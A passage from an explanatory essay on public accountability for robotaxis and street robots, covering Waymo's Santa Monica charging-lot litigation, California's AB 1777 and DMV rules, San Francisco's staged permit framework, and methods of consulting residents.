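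On July 27, 2026, a judge ordered the lots to close overnight until the trial. The judge accepted that both sides had tried to reduce the noise, lights and traffic but found no evidence that they had succeeded well enough "to eliminate the public nuisance" (ruling quoted in Casuso, *Judge Halts Waymo's Overnight Operations*, 2026). The judge decided that the harm to residents outweighed the harm to Waymo, because the company could still offer night rides with cars charged during the day (City of Santa Monica, *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations*, 2026).

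The quiet lasted less than three weeks. On August 14, an appeals court suspended the order while it considered a longer suspension (City of Santa Monica, *Court of Appeal temporarily stays Waymo injunction*, 2026). In September, the court suspended the order for the rest of the appeal. *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute* (Hall, 2026) describes the injunction as overturned, but the appeals court hasn't decided whether the lots are a nuisance. In the meantime, the lots can run all night, almost two years after they opened.

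### Why the outcomes differed

Waymo responded to complaints in both cities, so responsiveness doesn't explain the difference between them. The San Francisco honking had one cause, which Waymo could remove with software while the cars kept charging in the same lot at the same hours. In Santa Monica, the noise and light came from the normal work of busy depots, with up to 58 cars at each site. Software could soften the beeps, but it couldn't stop workers from talking or cars from driving over manhole covers.

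Waymo also lost almost nothing by stopping its cars from honking at each other in a parking lot, whereas it told the court that charging overnight in Santa Monica was essential to its service across Los Angeles. The city says it repeatedly proposed changes short of shutting down and that Waymo refused them, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Santa Monica calls Waymo charging sites a 'public nuisance'*. One later demand was to keep cars from circulating overnight within half a mile of the lots, which would have affected riders as well as the depot.

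The city shares responsibility for the delay. It approved 24-hour charging next to homes before anyone could hear the noise, and at first said it had no authority over it. A three-month trial permit for overnight charging, with a noise limit and a sound meter at the nearest bedroom window, would have settled most of the factual dispute early. Santa Monica has since adopted rules for charging sites near homes.

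### Police notices and emergency zones

On July 1, 2026, a California law called AB 1777 gave state officials new powers over driverless cars. Previously, police could not cite a driverless car for a moving violation because there was no driver to ticket. Now an officer who observes a violation can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which records the alleged violation, its date, time and place, and the car's license plate. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours.

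A notice is much weaker than a traffic ticket. According to Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, it creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can contest it. Critics quoted by Land Line, a trucking magazine, objected that the law didn't specify what happens to a company that receives a notice or fails to report one.

The California DMV's own rules partly fill this gap. The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, locations and speed, or the weather its cars may drive in, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) adds that the DMV can demand information about "risky vehicle behavior". A limit in one state can also affect driving elsewhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its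 self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that after the DMV took Waymo off California's freeways in November, the company stopped driving on freeways nationwide.

AB 1777 also lets emergency officials close an area to a company's cars by sending the company a message. The company then has two minutes to tell its fleet to leave or avoid the area. Officials must also be able to reach a remote worker within 30 seconds, by phone or through the car's speaker and microphone. That worker must be able to stop the car, move it as an official directs, or let the official move it, according to the law's text on FindLaw. If Waymo had met the 30-second standard during the blackout, dispatchers would have waited at most about 15 minutes in total across their 31 calls.

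The two-minute limit applies only to the company's instruction for the cars to leave. A car that has stalled or is stuck in traffic can't leave, however quickly the instruction arrives. The law also defines an emergency as sudden and unexpected, so an expected holiday crowd may not qualify.

For years, firefighters had asked for a quicker way to reach the companies, and AB 1777 gives them one. It does much less for other bystanders. A bus passenger can't issue a notice, and the passenger's video may not be enough because an officer has to observe the violation. The law also doesn't help someone kept awake by a charging lot next door.

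The DMV's new reporting rules may be more useful to residents in the long run. Companies now have to report hard braking, immobilized vehicles and the miles they drive. Hard braking is close to what Waymo's neighbors in Chandler complained about in 2018.

### San Francisco's proposal for staged permits

San Francisco's transportation planners want companies to meet limits on crashes, and on the kinds of stops that residents complain about, before each expansion. They published a draft framework in August 2025, and their board approved it the next month in the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Resolution Approving the Conceptual Safety-Focused Autonomous Vehicle Permitting Framework* (2025). The framework has no legal force because the state issues the permits.

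A company would start by testing with a safety driver, then run a driverless pilot without fares, and then go through three commercial stages. It could run up to 50 cars for every 250,000 residents in the pilot and up to 1,000 in the last stage. At first the cars would drive only in the evening, mainly in quieter neighborhoods and at up to 25 miles per hour.

Each limit is a rate:

rate = number of events / miles driven × 100 million

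The table lists what a company would need to achieve before entering each stage. All limits are in events per 100 million miles.

| Requirement | Driverless pilot | Commercial 1 | Commercial 2 | Commercial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles completed, without a driver unless noted | 2,000,000 (safety driver on board) | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Unplanned stops over 2 minutes | 500,000 | 167,000 | 25,000 | 12,500 |
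| Unplanned stops over 15 minutes | 50,000 | 17,000 | 2,500 | 1,300 |
| Vehicle retrievals | 7,000 | 3,000 | 400 | 200 |
| Obstructions of first responders | 7,000 | 3,000 | 400 | 200 |

At every stage, the company would also have to stay below 132 property-damage-only crashes, 75 injuries and 1.33 deaths per 100 million miles. These are national averages for human drivers, except that the figure for deaths excludes drunk drivers. The planners call them placeholders and suggest replacing them with local figures.

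For the last stage, the limits work out to one two-minute stop every 8,000 miles and one retrieval every 500,000 miles. The 63 retrievals after the December 2025 blackout would have used up Waymo's allowance for 31.5 million miles, or about eight weeks of its nationwide driving at the current pace.

The planners tested the scheme on an imaginary company called Omicron, which had one minor crash in its first 308,638 driverless miles. That is a rate of 324 crashes per 100 million miles, far above the limit of 132. But any company that crashed once that early would fail, since a company with one crash has to drive about 758,000 miles before its rate falls below the limit. Omicron therefore got provisional status, which let it keep driving as long as its rate fell every quarter. The planners also want regulators to consider who caused a crash and how bad it was, and to explain their decision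 in writing whether or not they act.

Chance strongly affects results at these distances. A company whose cars crash as often as the human average would have about a 62% chance of being under the crash limit after 1 million miles. If they crashed twice as often, it would still have a 26% chance. Death counts are even less informative. After 5 million miles, a company with a death rate ten times the limit would have about an even chance of no deaths.

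Stops are much more common, so they distinguish between companies sooner. The limit for entering the last stage allows 625 two-minute stops in 5 million miles, and luck would usually change that count by only a few percent. In the simulation, two-minute stops delayed Omicron the longest. Without them, it could have entered the last stage in October 2025 instead of April 2027. Residents' complaints about blocked streets therefore point to a measure that is useful even to regulators who care mostly about safety, provided that companies whose vehicles stall often also tend to have other problems.

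The DMV's 2026 rules also require staged testing, but only 50,000 miles in each testing phase for ordinary cars. San Francisco's planners would require 2 million miles with a safety driver and 1 million without one before a company could charge fares.

### Asking people before they protest

A developer can also learn what people will object to before putting a machine on the street. *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 15 people with mobility disabilities and eight people who design or study robots. The disabled participants felt they would have to compete with robots for space on the sidewalk. The robot designers said that companies often deal with accessibility only after something goes wrong.

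The researchers then held four workshops, each pairing a disabled person with a robot designer to work out what an accessible robot would be like. In the interviews, disabled participants had also compared robots that steer around pedestrians with robots that stop and wait. Stopping is not always safer, because a robot that stops on a curb ramp can leave a wheelchair user in the road, as one did to Emily Ackerman in Pittsburgh. When she described the incident, some people accused her of "whining" because no car had hit her. A designer who had spent 90 minutes with a wheelchair user would probably have understood the danger.

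These workshops produced ideas but didn't change any robot in service, and they took place over video, so nobody had to get past a real robot. A company could go further by paying disabled testers to use sidewalks alongside its robots and giving those testers the power to delay a launch.

Workshops are good for finding problems that designers miss, but a randomly chosen panel is better than a handful of workshop participants for judging what a whole city would accept. Unlike the people who answered the alderman's survey in Chicago, the panel's members don't select themselves, and they have time to hear from firefighters, blind riders and taxi drivers before they decide. Ireland used such a panel to consider abortion, a much harder question. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens recommended relaxing the country's near-total ban. The government held a referendum the next year, and 66% voted to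 remove the ban from the constitution. The assembly mattered partly because parliament had committed in advance to consider its report.

A city could ask a panel of randomly chosen residents to consider a question that engineers can't answer from data, such as how assertively robotaxis should drive. But a random panel can easily miss small groups. If one resident in 100 uses a wheelchair, a panel of 50 has about a 60% chance of including no wheelchair users, so a city that relied only on the panel might never hear about problems at curb ramps.

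AI developers have tried a similar method for chatbots. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for how an AI should behave. Anthropic trained one model on the principles that won broad support and another on principles it had written itself. The two did about equally well on tests of language and math, and the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. Anthropic later added one of those principles, on respect for disability rights, to the set it uses for Claude.

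That change is real but small, and Anthropic chose which principle to adopt. Street robots would be a harder test, because a public rule against stopping on curb ramps or charging at night could cost a company money on every trip.

### How listening can go wrong

A company that judges itself by complaints may reduce the complaints without reducing the harm. Waymo offered its San Francisco neighbors ice cream, which was a friendly gesture because the company also fixed the honking. Without the fix, the ice cream might still have made people less likely to complain. In Santa Monica, Waymo cited the city's September 2025 statement that noise complaints had subsided. Less than two months later, dozens of Waymo cars lined up in the alley late at night and woke people again. A company can avoid this mistake by measuring the harm directly, for example with a sound meter. A meter would also have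 shown whether Waymo's lots exceeded the noise limits, which Waymo argued the city had never shown.

Many stalled cars also go unreported, partly because witnesses wouldn't think to call 911, according to an explanation quoted by the California Assembly Transportation Committee. A city therefore needs the companies' stoppage data as well as its residents' calls.

Consultation can also fail to change anything. In Los Angeles, city departments meet Waymo in a working group and report incidents involving traffic and police officers, according to LADOT (2025). Regular meetings are much better than an unanswered hotline, but they don't give the city power to require a fix. Before asking for anyone's views, a company or city should state which decisions are still open and when it will reply. It should then answer each recommendation in writing, including the ones it rejects. If it has already decided,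 it should say so instead of holding a consultation.

Video that proves a robotaxi blocked a ramp may also identify the person who reported it, and a company could search its recordings for critics. Companies have good reason to give police video of someone smashing a windshield. A sensible rule would let them use recordings to investigate a specific complaint or crime, but not to track people who protest. Staff who handle complaints should not share the names of people who complain with the company's lawyers or security team unless there is evidence of a crime. People who appear in recordings should also be able to get copies. Sherman Watson, who was inside a Waymo when two people attacked it, couldn't get the company to give him the video.

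A company that listens to complaints may also give the loudest people a veto. At least 15 people complained about the Santa Monica lots, while Waymo provided more than 50,000 rides that started or ended in the city in one month. Because losing sleep every night is much worse than waiting a few more minutes for a car, a company can't decide fairly just by counting people, which would always favor the riders. The judge compared how badly each side would suffer and asked whether Waymo had another way to provide the rides. A company can do the same before anyone sues, and can reasonably refuse a demand when the harm is slight or the remedy would hurt many other people.

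### Does responding reward vandalism?

If a company changes its service after someone slashes its tires, other people may learn that slashing tires works. In Chandler, for example, Waymo withdrew its vans from some neighborhoods where people had harassed its drivers, which was probably what those people wanted. A company that responds this way often enough could attract more attacks, and its employees would bear most of the risk.

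The usual reply is that police and prosecutors can deal with the crime while engineers investigate whether the car is faulty. A person who slashes a tire after a near miss can be guilty of vandalism and still be right about the near miss. If the company refused to check, the car could endanger someone who had no part in the vandalism.

Some incentive to attack remains, because an attack may still get a problem looked at sooner. A company can limit that incentive by asking whether it would make the same change if the information had come in a polite letter. If so, it should make the change. If it would act only because it fears another attack, it should refuse and protect its staff in other ways. The attacker's goal also matters. Someone who wants robotaxis gone gains nothing from software that makes the cars stall less, but gets what they want if the company leaves the neighborhood.

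Ignoring peaceful complaints also gives people a reason to escalate. White wrote to Waymo and felt that nobody was listening, while Tung's livestream led one of the company's directors to apologize in person. Tung did nothing wrong, but a neighbor could conclude that only publicity works, and a more reckless one might try something worse. A company can reduce this incentive by answering ordinary complaints within a few days.

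In Santa Monica, Waymo accused one resident of blocking the entrances, vandalizing cars and harassing workers, and said this had led to 53 police reports. It blamed that person for about 15% of the reported congestion. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Waymo Santa Monica charging lots banned from overnight operations* reports that the company also told the court that residents' interference had contributed to the disruption. Even if all of this is true, about 85% of the congestion had other causes, and at least 14 other people had complained. The police could pursue the accused resident while the court considered the other residents' loss of sleep.
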